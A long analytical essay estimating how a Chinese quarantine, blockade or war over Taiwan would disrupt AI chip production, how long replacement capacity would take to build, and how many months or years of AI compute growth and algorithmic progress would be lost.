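Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025) reported that all manufacturing stops at the 20% electricity level. A fab on 8% of its usual power would in practice make nothing, since it needs much of its usual power just to keep its air clean and its machines stable.

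These chip figures are assumptions in the model, and the games didn't test them. A government facing blackouts in hospitals and homes might cut power to the fabs earlier, or it might keep them supplied longer because they are its strongest argument for foreign help. The games also assumed that Taiwan's last nuclear plant was still running, but it closed in May 2025, which removed another 6% of generating capacity.

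The gas result casts more doubt on the quarantine scenario's assumption that most fabs would keep running. Gas ran out even when China used only its coast guard. The shipping experts whom Cancian and his colleagues consulted all expected commercial lines to obey a Chinese notice to stay away, so boarding a few ships could be enough to stop commercial traffic to the ports. However, Taiwan's military was able to defeat an operation by the coast guard alone, and a quarantine that lets most tankers pass inspection would not cause the same shortage.

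### The Strait of Hormuz as a partial test

Taiwan lost part of its fuel supply in 2026, when the war between the United States, Israel and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, to its usual tanker traffic. In March, Tom's Hardware's *Global chip supply chain under threat as US-Iran conflict enters third week* reported that the Middle East supplied 37% of the fuel for Taiwan's gas-dependent grid and that Taiwan held only 11 days of gas in reserve. Its headline described the closure as "days away from crippling Taiwan's semiconductor industry". Gas generates almost half of Taiwan's electricity, so if the 37% refers to gas, about 18% of the island's electricity was at risk.

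The same article gave reasons to doubt the headline. Taiwanese officials had already secured gas and oil supplies until mid-May and were negotiating with the United States about supplies for June. Helium, which fabs use for cooling and other steps, was a smaller concern because the United States and Australia could supply it. A Bloomberg Economics analyst expected chipmakers to favour AI chips over less profitable products if helium did run short.

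TSMC's output then kept growing. It shipped 4.476 million wafers in the third quarter, about 10% more than in the second, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026). That puts second-quarter shipments at about 4.1 million, even though the quarter included the weeks after the secured supplies were due to end. Europa Press' *TSMC aumentó un 59,7% su facturación en octubre* (2026) reported that revenue in the first ten months of the year was 43.3% higher than a year earlier. Revenue alone would be weak evidence, because TSMC could earn more from fewer wafers by raising prices or selling newer chips. But wafer shipments rose too, so the fabs very probably had no serious shortage of power or helium. These figures don't show what Taiwan paid for replacement gas or whether other industries had to use less.

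The closure shows that 11 days of gas reserves can last much longer if new deliveries keep arriving, so the fabs wouldn't necessarily stop on day 12. Taiwan could still buy gas elsewhere and bring it in by sea, and it could do the same in a loose quarantine, though at a higher price.

A blockade would take away that option. The Hormuz closure cut Taiwan off from one group of suppliers, but its own ports stayed open. In a blockade, suppliers worldwide would have gas to sell, but few ships could deliver it. The wargame assumed that Taiwan would have only two gas tankers under its own flag in 2028. The Hormuz closure also left Taiwan's airports open, so it didn't test what would happen to chip exports or to chemicals supplied by air. It is good evidence that TSMC can cope with an expensive fuel shortage, but almost no evidence of how TSMC would cope if Taiwan were cut off.

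### Stocks and chips in transit

Data centres would still receive chips at the start of a blockade, because some finished chips would already be in warehouses abroad and others would be in transit or in half-built servers in Mexico and the United States. Chips in transit or in half-built servers are often called inventory, but they differ from a true stockpile.

Suppose a chip takes two months to get from Taiwan to a working data centre, and a blockade stops exports for a year. Chips that have already left Taiwan keep going into service for the first two months. When exports resume, the first new chips take two months to go into service. Data centres therefore still go without new chips for a full year, starting two months after the blockade begins. Chips in transit delay the shortage but don't shorten it. A stockpile of spare chips does shorten it, because data centres don't have to refill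 the stockpile before installing new chips.

Such stockpiles are probably small. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in early 2026 that cloud companies, which buy from TSMC's customers, named its chips as the bottleneck in building data centres. Companies that are short of chips install them as soon as they can. TSMC also can't meet demand even at full capacity, so buyers who saw a conflict coming could stockpile only by leaving chips unused or getting chips that would otherwise go to other buyers. There are exceptions, such as Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that chips might sit in storage because the company lacked powered buildings to put them in.

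If one month's worth of production is in spare stock outside Taiwan, it would add 8% of normal output over a one-year blockade, more than double the 3% from surviving factories. Over three years of war, it would add less than 3%. Unfinished chips in Taiwan are harder to count on, because even the wafers that survive a loss of power would still be inside the blockade.

### Surviving output in each scenario

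Surviving output here means new AI chips that reach their buyers during the disruption, as a share of what would have reached them in peacetime. It leaves out stocks and new factories, and uses capacity as it stood in late 2026:

surviving output = share made abroad + share made in Taiwan × fabs' output × share that gets out

In the middle case for a quarantine, the fabs run at 85% of normal output and 95% of their chips leave Taiwan, mostly by air. Supply is then 3% + 97% × 0.85 × 0.95, or about 80% of normal. The low case applies the wargame's result for a complete fuel cutoff to 13 weeks. If the fabs average 80% for the first eight weeks and 8% for the remaining five, they produce 52% of normal output, and about 50% of the usual supply reaches buyers. In the high case, most tankers pass inspection and the only damage is delays.

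In the middle case of a blockade, Taiwan exports nothing for a year and only the 3% from abroad remains. In the low case, sites abroad can package hardly any of Arizona's processors. In the high case, all of the packaging that TSMC doesn't control is abroad and usable, and Arizona makes only AI chips, so output abroad reaches 10%. Convoys also restore power, and Taiwan exports half its normal output during the second half of the year, which brings the total to about 30%.

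The middle value for war is the same as for a blockade, because a fab supplies no chips whether it is closed or destroyed. In the low case, the fighting also cuts off memory and packaging from South Korea. In the high case, the 10% from abroad continues, but Taiwan exports nothing.

| Scenario | Low | Middle | High | Production lost in the middle case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, 3 months | 50% | 80% | 95% | 0.6 months |
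| Blockade, 1 year | 1% | 3% | 30% | 11.6 months |
| War, 3 years | 0% | 3% | 10% | 35 months |

The last column gives the loss in months of normal production, calculated as the length of the disruption multiplied by the share of production lost. It understates the loss if production would otherwise have grown. The values for war are the least certain, because three years is long enough for new packaging lines in Arizona to open.

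## How long it would take to replace the lost production

The recovery time depends mostly on whether Taiwan's fabs are destroyed. If a blockade leaves them intact, they could return to full output about nine months after it ends. If a war destroys them, plants elsewhere would probably reach half of the former AI chip output in the fourth year and all of it in the sixth. Published estimates range from 20 months to 20 years, largely because they cover different losses.

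### What the published estimates assume

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a report's estimate that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. The essay doesn't give the report's assumptions about engineers, tools or materials from Taiwan. The estimate probably describes the gap in technology rather than the time needed to replace TSMC's output, because building a fab and starting it up takes longer than 20 months. Samsung or Intel could match TSMC's best process in that time and still make only a fraction of its wafers.

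The 15-year figure comes from ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, a 2022 podcast transcript. Its introduction describes a scenario in which war or an embargo destroys Taiwan's whole chip industry. World production then falls to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years while other countries spend trillions of dollars rebuilding the fabs and tools and relearning the engineering. The introduction gives no calculation for this figure. One guest, Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association, says that a few years is an optimistic estimate for building new fabs, and that without Taiwan's engineers the rest of the world would be at least a decade behind.

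Taken literally, the 15-year estimate is too pessimistic. More than half of the world's chipmaking capacity is outside Taiwan, and much of it is far more advanced than anything from the early 2000s. Output could fall that far only if most of those fabs stopped too. Some might, since Taiwanese companies dominate the supply of certain materials, but the fabs would have to go many years without finding substitutes for them. The estimate also predates TSMC's production in Arizona.

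| Estimate | What has to recover | Taiwan's engineers, tools and inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months, cited in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* | Other companies' technology | Not stated |
| More than several years, Project 2049 Institute and US-Taiwan Business Council's *United States, Taiwan, and Semiconductors* (2023) | All chips made in Taiwan | Depends on the cause of the disruption |
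| 15 years, ChinaTalk | Taiwan's whole chip industry | All lost |
| 15 to 20 years, an analyst cited by TechSpot | The US electronics industry | Lost, together with South Korea's |

None of these estimates is specific to AI chips, whose production should recover sooner. If AI uses a third of TSMC's leading-edge wafers, as assumed earlier, a government that prioritized AI chips would have to replace only that third.

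### Fabs that reopen after a blockade

After a blockade, Taiwan would first have to restore a stable electricity supply, and homes and hospitals might get power before the fabs. The fabs would then need clean air, pure water, gases and chemicals. Engineers, including some from foreign equipment makers, would check the machines and run test wafers before production restarted. A leading-edge wafer takes about three months to process, and packaging and delivery take several more weeks.

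Fabs can take weeks to recover from even a short stoppage. *Understanding Interactions Between Chip Architecture and Uncertainties in Semiconductor Supply and Demand* (2023) reports that Samsung's Texas plant lost about 71,000 wafers, worth about $300 million, after the winter storm of 2021. Samsung needed more than a month to return the plant to normal. An earthquake in 2016 delayed some deliveries from TMSC's site in Tainan by up to 50 days. In both cases, the company's other sites kept running and foreign specialists could come to help. After a blockade, every fab in Taiwan would need the same specialists at once.

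Allow two months to restart, three for the wafers and one for packaging and delivery. The first new chips then reach buyers six months after the blockade ends. If output climbs steadily to its former level over the next three months, the restart costs 7.5 months of production:

production lost in the restart = 6 + 3 × 0.5 = 7.5 months

If the fabs ran at 80% for the first eight weeks of the blockade, about 1.5 months' worth of finished chips would be waiting in Taiwan when it ended. Subtracting these leaves six months of production lost after the blockade, so the total loss from a one-year blockade would be about 17.6 months of production, rather than the 11.6 months lost while it lasted.

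Chip output might recover before its growth rate does. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) notes that even the risk of war could make companies hesitate to invest in Taiwan. After an actual blockade, TSMC might restart its old fabs there but build most of its new ones abroad.

### Could China run captured fabs?

An invasion could also leave the fabs standing under Chinese control. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, say China would then need skilled engineers from companies such as TSMC and ASML who were willing to work, and a steady supply of foreign inputs. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours military restraint, expects China to have trouble with both and calls the captured industry a "hollow prize". The United States and its allies could cut off the foreign inputs.

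Taiwan could disable the fabs without blowing them up. Technicians could damage the photomasks, the plates that carry a chip's pattern, or contaminate the mirrors inside the lithography machines. Yadav and Reason consider this more credible than demolition, and think individual engineers might do it without orders. Someone abroad might also disable the machines' software.

China would still have some advantages. TSMC had about 73,000 employees when Yadav and Reason wrote, and Taiwan could evacuate only a small share of them. Engineers from SMIC, China's largest foundry, could fill some of the gaps. By 2022, SMIC had made a 7-nanometre chip with older lithography machines, although slowly and with many defects, so China could probably run the older production lines with less foreign help. Yadav and Reason also doubt that other countries would keep up sanctions against an economy as large as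 China's.

These advantages make an eventual restart more plausible, but China would still have to repair any sabotage, win over enough staff and find spare parts before it could make chips in quantity. It would also need chip designs, because American companies would be unlikely to hand theirs over. A reasonable guess is that restarting the older lines would take two years or more, and the newest ones considerably longer. Buyers outside China might get none of the output, in which case the restart would do little to replace the supply they had lost.

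*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports on Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about competition over AI. In about a third of the most recent games, compute was the leading factor in China's actions toward Taiwan. In those games, China seized TSMC's fabs, which set Western AI companies back significantly. China sometimes gained compute, but only if it could resume production. A role-playing game is poor evidence on whether real engineers would help restart the fabs.

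China might keep more of the staff and suppliers if it bought TSMC instead of taking it by force. In a scenario from Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon*, a blockade cuts TSMC's market value from $700 billion to $300 billion. Chinese buyers then offer to buy 51% of the company, which would cost about $153 billion, and Beijing promises safe passage for ships and aircraft once the deal closes. The fabs could then reopen on roughly the same schedule as after a blockade. But this would work only if the United States and the Netherlands let their companies keep supplying a Chinese-controlled TSMC.

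### Building new fabs

A war could also destroy the fabs. Tom's Hardware reported an analyst's theory that Beijing might prefer destroying them to capturing them. The fabs' owners would then have to build replacements abroad or rebuild in Taiwan after the war.

According to IntelliNews, an advanced fab takes three to five years to become operational and can cost more than $20 billion, provided that workers, materials and equipment are available. TSMC's first Arizona fab was within that range, taking more than four years from announcement to volume production. The second is already built, so it could start production much sooner than a fab that is still only planned.

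A new fab also needs lithography machines. *Dispersing the Fabs* puts ASML's output at about 50 extreme-ultraviolet machines a year and says that buyers must order them years in advance. This sounds like a severe limit, but a rough calculation suggests that it matters less for AI chips. The estimate of 1.5 million leading-edge wafers a quarter implies 500,000 a month, of which AI takes about 167,000. Assume that a machine makes 150 exposures an hour for 600 hours a month, and that each wafer needs 20 exposures:

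wafers per machine = 150 × 600 / 20 = 4,500 a month

machines needed for AI = 167,000 / 4,500 ≈ 37

That is about nine months of ASML's production. ASML could send the machines it had been building for Taiwan to customers elsewhere. Replacing all of TSMC's leading-edge wafers would take about 111 machines, or more than two years of production. In either case, engineers would need months to install the machines and get them working with the rest of the fab's equipment.

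The slowest part may be reaching a good yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Chipmakers often estimate it with a simple formula:

yield = e^(−chip area × defects per unit of area)

A large AI processor covers about 8 square centimetres and a phone processor about 1. In an experienced fab with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45% of the AI processors and 90% of the phone processors would have no defects. In a new fab with 0.5 defects per square centimetre, those shares would be 2% and 61%. Usable yields are higher because chip companies can switch off faulty sections and sell the rest. Even so, a new fab could make phone chips profitably long before it could make many AI processors.

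Engineers lower the defect rate by running wafers, finding what went wrong and adjusting hundreds of steps. TSMC's most experienced people do much of this work in Taiwan. In the ChinaTalk discussion, Hassan Khan, a specialist in engineering and public policy, recalls TSMC's leaders saying that sending their best engineers to Arizona means two days of travel, and that video calls are less effective. If those engineers survive and can leave Taiwan, they could help new fabs reach good yields. Otherwise, companies elsewhere would have to work out much of this for themselves.

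### Samsung, Intel and phone capacity

Samsung and Intel have advanced fabs, but they can't make a chip designed for TSMC's process until it is redesigned for theirs. Designers lay out a chip's billions of transistors and wires to fit one foundry's rules for size and spacing. They also use ready-made blocks, such as memory circuits and connections to other chips, that work only on that process. To switch foundries, they have to replace the blocks, redraw much of the chip and check its speed and heat again. The new foundry then makes masks and runs test wafers, which often reveal faults that require another round of fixes and tests.

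Redesigning a chip for another foundry would take roughly 12 to 18 months, and test wafers and early production another six to 12, or about two years in all. Designs that already exist for another foundry would avoid most of this delay. Samsung made Nvidia's 2020 gaming GPUs, while TSMC made its main data-centre processor. Samsung might be able to make those old GPUs again within months, but they are far slower than current AI chips.

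Samsung is the strongest substitute because it combines leading-edge logic with large-scale memory production, as Marciniak notes. Intel makes mostly its own products and is still trying to win outside customers. Jacobs reports that Nvidia has agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel and work with it on AI chips, which could give Intel a head start. But neither company keeps large advanced fabs idle for an emergency. US expansion is also slow compared with the possible loss. According to Jacobs, projects under way should raise American chip capacity by about half by 2030, to only about 10% of world output.

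Switching capacity from phone chips to AI chips would be faster. Both can use the same process and machines, so TSMC could load masks for an AI processor it already makes and have finished wafers about three months later. This would help most after a blockade. Once the reopened fabs reached a third of their former leading-edge output, they could make as many AI wafers as before, if phone and computer makers waited for their chips. Packaging capacity would limit any further increase.

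### What the synthetic rubber programme could speed up

The United States has replaced a vital import from Asia in wartime before. In early 1942 Japan conquered Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, which cut off about 90% of America's natural rubber. The country had been using more than 600,000 tons a year and made very little synthetic rubber, but production rose quickly:

| Year | US synthetic rubber production, approximate long tons |
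|---|---|
| 1941 | 8,000 |
| 1942 | 22,000 |
| 1943 | 230,000 |
| 1944 | 760,000 |
| 1945 | 820,000 |

The government spent about $700 million on some 50 plants. That is roughly $13 billion in today's money, less than the price of one leading-edge fab. The government owned the plants and paid rubber, oil and chemical companies to run them, under contracts arranged by a government agency called the Rubber Reserve Company. In December 1941 the main companies agreed to share patents and technical knowledge, and settled on a common recipe for a general-purpose rubber made from butadiene and styrene.

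The programme started badly, with agencies competing for materials and politicians arguing over whether to make butadiene from oil or from grain alcohol. In September 1942 a committee led by the financier Bernard Baruch recommended putting one official in charge and continuing with the existing designs. Roosevelt gave the job to William Jeffers, a railway executive. The government also reduced demand for rubber by rationing petrol and lowering speed limits to save tyres.

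In the rubber programme, state orders and money removed obstacles similar to those an emergency chip programme would face. A government could pay for plants before they had customers, speed up permits, and give AI chips first claim on machines and on capacity used for phone chips. It could also press companies to share designs. Whether it would have the legal powers to do this is a separate question. The rubber programme suggests that such measures can save years when companies already know how to make the product.

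In 1942, American companies already knew much of what they needed to make synthetic rubber. German chemists had developed the type they used before the war, Standard Oil of New Jersey held rights to the German patents, and American tyre makers had run small plants of their own. The programme could make butadiene, the main ingredient, from either oil or alcohol, and alcohol supplied most of it while the oil-based plants were late. The rubber was worse than natural rubber for heavy tyres but good enough for most others. A chip programme, by contrast, would depend on a single supplier of the most advanced lithography machines and on engineers' experience from years of running a process. Doubling the budget would not double how fast engineers learn from test wafers, and a large processor with a fault in the wrong place may not work at all.

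Packaging is closer to the rubber case because companies outside Taiwan already know several ways to do it, a packaging plant costs much less than a fab, and its equipment comes from more suppliers. It is also the step with the least capacity abroad, so a crash programme would probably make the most progress on packaging in the first two years.

### A possible recovery after the fabs are destroyed

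Suppose a war destroys Taiwan's fabs at the start of 2027, TSMC's Arizona fabs keep running, and governments give AI chips priority from the first month. Suppose also that Arizona makes only AI chips at first, that its second fab and Samsung and Intel, making redesigned chips, add wafers from the second and third years, and that new fabs start up from the fourth. The figures below are illustrative shares of AI chip output before the war.

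| Year after the loss | Wafers | Packaging | Finished AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 17% | 12% | 12% |
| 3 | 30% | 35% | 30% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 5 | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The production lost each year adds up to 3.3 years of output at the former level. Packaging limits production for the first two years, and wafers limit it from the third year on.

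The result depends heavily on whether Taiwan's engineers can leave. If they can't, output might stay at 12% for two more years before the same recovery began. The loss would then rise to about 5.1 years of production, and AI chip output would return to its former level in the eighth year.

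## How lost chips turn into lost time

A two-year outage in which 10% of production survives would set the world's stock of AI compute back by about 1.8 years. AI progress would probably be set back less, because researchers would keep finding better methods. The setback would be a little under a year if they kept up their usual pace, but the full 1.8 years if methods improve only as fast as compute grows.

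### The delay in hardware growth

Let the installed stock be 1 when the outage begins, and let it grow by a factor of g a year in peacetime. After L years on trend it would reach g^L. When a stock grows steadily, production at any moment runs at ln(g) times the stock per year, where ln is the natural logarithm. If a share f of pre-war production survives for L years:

stock after the outage = 1 + f × ln(g) × L

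The delay is the time the stock would have needed in peacetime to grow from this level to the trend level:

delay in years = ln(trend stock / actual stock) / ln(g)

Take g = 3.3, f = 10% and L = 2. The logarithm of 3.3 is 1.19, so:

stock after the outage = 1 + 0.1 × 1.19 × 2 = 1.24

trend stock = 3.3² = 10.9

delay = ln(10.9 / 1.24) / 1.19 = 1.8 years

The world would have about a ninth of the compute it would otherwise have had. The industry is growing fast enough to close a ninefold gap in less than two years.

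The growth rate of 3.3 comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, and describes total computing capacity since 2022. That period includes an unusual surge in 2023, when Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions of compute were growing about sixfold a year. Since 2024, quarterly additions have grown 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

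The newer figure measures chips sold each quarter, whereas g is the growth of the whole stock. The two rates converge if production grows steadily for long enough, and they seem to be doing so. The stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts a year's growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times. With g = 2.5, whose logarithm is 0.916:

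stock after the outage = 1 + 0.1 × 0.916 × 2 = 1.18

trend stock = 2.5² = 6.25

delay = ln(6.25 / 1.18) / 0.916 = 1.8 years

With slower growth, the gap in compute shrinks from ninefold to about fivefold, but the delay hardly changes because the industry also takes longer to close a given gap. For small values of f, the delay is approximately (1 − f) × L. Readers who dispute the growth rate can therefore set it aside at this stage and debate how many chips survive and for how long.

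The size of the gap still matters to anyone who needs a fixed amount of compute. It would be widest for running AI agents, which work through long chains of steps, because newer chips have improved more at this than at raw calculation. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for such work grew 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a two-year outage would leave the world with a sixteenth of the capacity it would have had on trend, although the delay would again be 1.8 years.

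### What the formula leaves out

If 10% of chips break down each year, the old chips shrink to 0.81 of the starting stock after two years, and the surviving production only just makes up the loss. The stock ends where it began, and the delay rises to two years. Breakdowns matter much less in peacetime because new chips soon make up most of the stock. Epoch AI estimates that, at past growth rates, newer Nvidia generations make up more of the stock than older ones about four years after the older ones came out. In an outage, the old chips would remain most of the world's stock.

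New chips also take time to enter service. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. Like chips in transit, chips awaiting installation would only postpone the shortage.

The delay depends most on how production restarts. The formula assumes that the stock returns to its old growth rate the day the outage ends. To do that from a stock of 1.18, producers would immediately have to make 18% more chips than before the war. If they restart at the pre-war level and expand production 2.5 times a year, the delay gradually rises from 1.8 years to the full two, because the chips made during the outage soon become a negligible part of the total. If production and the stock instead grow only twofold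 a year, each year of slower growth adds three months to the delay.

Plants outside Taiwan could also expand during the outage, which would shorten the delay. If the surviving 10% grew 2.5-fold a year, the stock would reach 1.53 and the delay would fall to 1.5 years. That growth rate is optimistic for the first year or two, when the only new fabs that could be finished are those already under construction.

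### Adding better methods

If methods improve by a factor of a per year, effective compute grows by g × a, and the delay becomes:

delay = (ln(hardware shortfall) + ln(shortfall in methods)) / ln(g × a)

Each shortfall is the trend level divided by the actual level. Let methods improve threefold a year throughout the outage. There is then no shortfall in methods, and its logarithm is zero. With g = 3.3, the hardware shortfall is 8.8 and effective compute normally grows 9.9 times a year:

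delay = ln(8.8) / ln(9.9) = 0.95 years

The same two-year outage costs about half as much time as before, because hardware was providing only about half of the growth.

| Algorithmic progress during the outage | Delay if g = 3.3 | Delay if g = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed, 3 times a year | 0.95 years | 0.83 years |
| Half speed, 1.7 times a year | 1.43 years | 1.37 years |
| Slows in proportion to compute growth | 1.82 years | 1.82 years |
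| Stops completely | 1.91 years | 1.92 years |

The growth rate now matters in the top row, because when hardware grows more slowly, methods account for more of the progress and losing the hardware causes less delay. If chip spending had levelled off before the conflict and g had fallen to 1.5, the delay in that row would be only about six months. But the delay varies more between rows than between columns, so we need to know how much algorithmic progress depends on compute.

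### Do better methods need more chips?

Researchers test a new method by training models with it. These models are usually small, and many ideas that work at small scale fail at a larger one. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that only the need for experiments limits algorithmic progress. The paper measures AI by its time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew exponentially.

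In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Algorithms improve faster when developers have more compute for experiments, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. After a while, the two effects settle into a fixed relation:

growth of algorithms = (λ / β) × growth of experimental compute

Here λ measures how strongly progress responds to experiments, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Both parts of progress then change with compute, so halving compute growth also halves the growth of the time horizon. When Whitfill and colleagues add research staff to the model and let hiring continue as before, the horizon's growth falls by 45% instead of 50%.

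They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth slows around 2028. In the model, this slowdown delays AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones slip further because less of the progress toward them happens before the slowdown. An outage followed by permanently slower growth would also delay them more.

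The evidence for the model covers only one of its two parts, the link between training compute and ability. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms. More training compute lengthened the time horizon by a similar proportion in both families. After an adjustment for how efficiently each model was trained, a single slope explained 95% of the variation within families. Whitfill and colleagues see this as support for the link, but they don't consider two families decisive. They did not test the other part, the assumption that experiments limit the search for better algorithms, which matters most here. They justify it as plausible and simple.

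Their data also gives a rate of algorithmic progress of about 3.5x per year. This is close to the 3x rate used above, but the 95% confidence interval is about 2x to 37x.

The proportional rule also fits a long slowdown better than a sudden stop. It holds once algorithms have had time to adjust, which takes months when compute is growing quickly and much longer when compute hardly grows at all. On the first day of an outage, researchers would still have every chip they had the day before, and could keep testing ideas at the same rate. Progress would slow only as the remaining ideas became too hard for the experiments they could afford. If experimental compute is frozen, the model's original equation gives:

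pace after t years = normal pace / (1 + λ × ln(g) × t)

The ratio λ / β does not determine λ, which also affects the delay. With λ = 1, meaning that twice the experimental compute doubles the pace of discovery, and g = 2.5, algorithms improve at 52% of the normal pace after one year and 35% after two. The average over two years is 57%, which puts the total delay at about 1.3 years. With λ = 0.5, it is 1.1 years. So even if experiments are the only limit, a two-year outage probably causes a delay closer to 1.25 years than to 1.8. The longer the outage, the closer the result comes to the proportional rule.

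### If AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues point out that their model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software ever faster without more chips. If one is possible and AI already does most of the research when the conflict starts, an outage might delay AI progress very little.

The dispute is about whether a large supply of researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) frames it with the elasticity of substitution, σ, an economist's measure of how easily one input replaces another. Above 1, labour can stand in for research compute, and below 1 each is of limited use without the other. Suppose the two start out equally important, AI multiplies research labour by ten and research compute stays the same:

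| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort after ten times more labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | None |
| 2 | 4.3 times | None |

If the elasticity is 0.5, even a million tireless AI researchers could at most double the research effort, because they would spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour. In the model, better software lets each chip do more research work, so the AI workforce can grow during an outage even if the number of chips does not. The paper acknowledges that experimental compute could be a strong complement to research labour and slow everything down, but its model leaves this effect out. The results therefore don't show whether automated research would get around a chip shortage.

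*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a forum post with a small simulation, suggests that automation would make chips more important. It first assumes that progress rises with the square root of compute, so a fifth of the trend compute would allow 45% of the normal pace. Once AI systems take over the research, the post argues, the amount of thinking is proportional to the chips they run on, and the pace drops to 20%. The simulation's dates deserve little weight because it assumes that the chip production that survives the invasion more than triples each year, starting in the first month. The argument itself is sound as long as software efficiency stays constant.

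In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, which developed the time-horizon measure, expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, with more investment in algorithms making up part of the difference. It also thought that AI would automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's researchers were already doubling their use of coding agents roughly every month, measured at the prices customers pay. Agents used on that scale compete with experiments for chips, and a company would have to ration both in an outage.

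No study has measured how algorithmic progress changes when compute stops growing, because compute has kept growing since the AI boom began. The most reasonable assumption seems to be that progress would continue at full speed for a few months and then gradually slow.

### The delay in each scenario

The same calculation, with g = 2.5, turns the estimated losses in the three scenarios into the delays below. Each delay is measured when production has returned to its pre-war level.

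| Scenario | Delay in hardware | Delay in effective compute, methods at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, 3 months | 0.8 months | 0.4 months |
| Blockade, 1 year, then a restart | 18 months | 8 months |
| War that destroys the fabs, 6-year recovery | 56 months | 25 months |

If progress on methods slows in proportion to compute, the hardware column also gives the total delay. For the quarantine, the difference between the hardware delay and the total delay is trivial. For the war, six years is long enough for a shortage of experiments to slow progress on methods substantially, so the total delay is probably well above 25 months.

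However, the war row compares the outcome with a peacetime in which the stock would have grown 244-fold in six years. Epoch AI finds that AI chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year, so buyers would have to increase their spending by about 68% a year, or 22-fold over six years, to sustain that growth. Total spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI argues in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* that such growth could continue only if AI dramatically accelerated the whole economy. If peacetime production had stayed flat, the hardware delay would be 3.3 years instead of 4.6. If a slowdown would have come in the 2030s anyway, a war would be responsible for only part of it.

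### Moving chips from customers to research

An AI company with a fixed number of chips can still give more of them to research. Serving customers uses a large share of those chips, and the company can quickly reduce that share by ending free access, raising prices, tightening usage limits, or answering most questions with a smaller model. It can then use the freed chips for experiments or training.

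Suppose a company uses half its compute for customers and half for research. If it cuts the customers' half by half, research gets 1.5 times as much:

time gained = ln(1.5) / ln(2.5) = 0.44 years, or about 5 months of hardware growth

Cutting off all customers would double research compute and gain nine months. A gain like this comes only once, so it would offset much more of a short outage than of a long one. It is also hard to use in full, because chips that serve customers are often spread over many sites. A large training run needs its chips close together with fast connections, though experiments need this less.

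Companies could also shift research compute from experiments to training runs. Whitfill and colleagues assume, based on an estimate for OpenAI, that only about a tenth of research compute goes into training runs and the rest goes to experiments. Raising the training share from 10% to 40% would quadruple the compute for the next large model and cut experiments by a third. Compute for frontier training runs has been growing fivefold a year, so a quadrupling equals about ten months of normal growth. New models could keep getting bigger for most of the first year of an outage, and outsiders might conclude that the shortage was harmless. The harm would appear later, because companies running fewer experiments would find fewer improvements.

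Customers would not easily give up their share of the chips. Demand for tokens, the small units of text AI companies use to measure usage, appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to a May 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of the year. They would rise much further in an outage, and each chip a company took from customers would cost it more revenue. A company with ample cash or a government contract could accept that loss, but one that pays for its GPU rentals with subscription revenue could not do so for long.

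The leading companies could also rent chips from everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest is used to recommend videos and advertisements or to run less advanced models. Large blocks of chips can change hands quickly. Anthropic, for example, agreed to rent xAI's whole Colossus 1 data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. Long contracts would slow such moves. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI mostly rents on multi-year terms. These would protect its own supply in a shortage, but other tenants with similar contracts may hold chips it can't get.

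OpenAI has been quadrupling its compute each year. If an outage lasted two years and 10% of production survived, a company growing at that rate would fall 1.9 years behind its previous path, or 1.4 years if it doubled its share of the world's compute. Gaining share helps the leading companies but doesn't increase the world total, and it would work better in an early conflict than a late one. Epoch AI calculates that if the top two companies began with 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled it each year while the world total tripled, they would hold about 80% within five years. If a conflict began then, they would find few other chips to rent. A government could also combine the fleets of rival companies, which would be a separate gain with its own drawbacks.

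### The loss to the world economy

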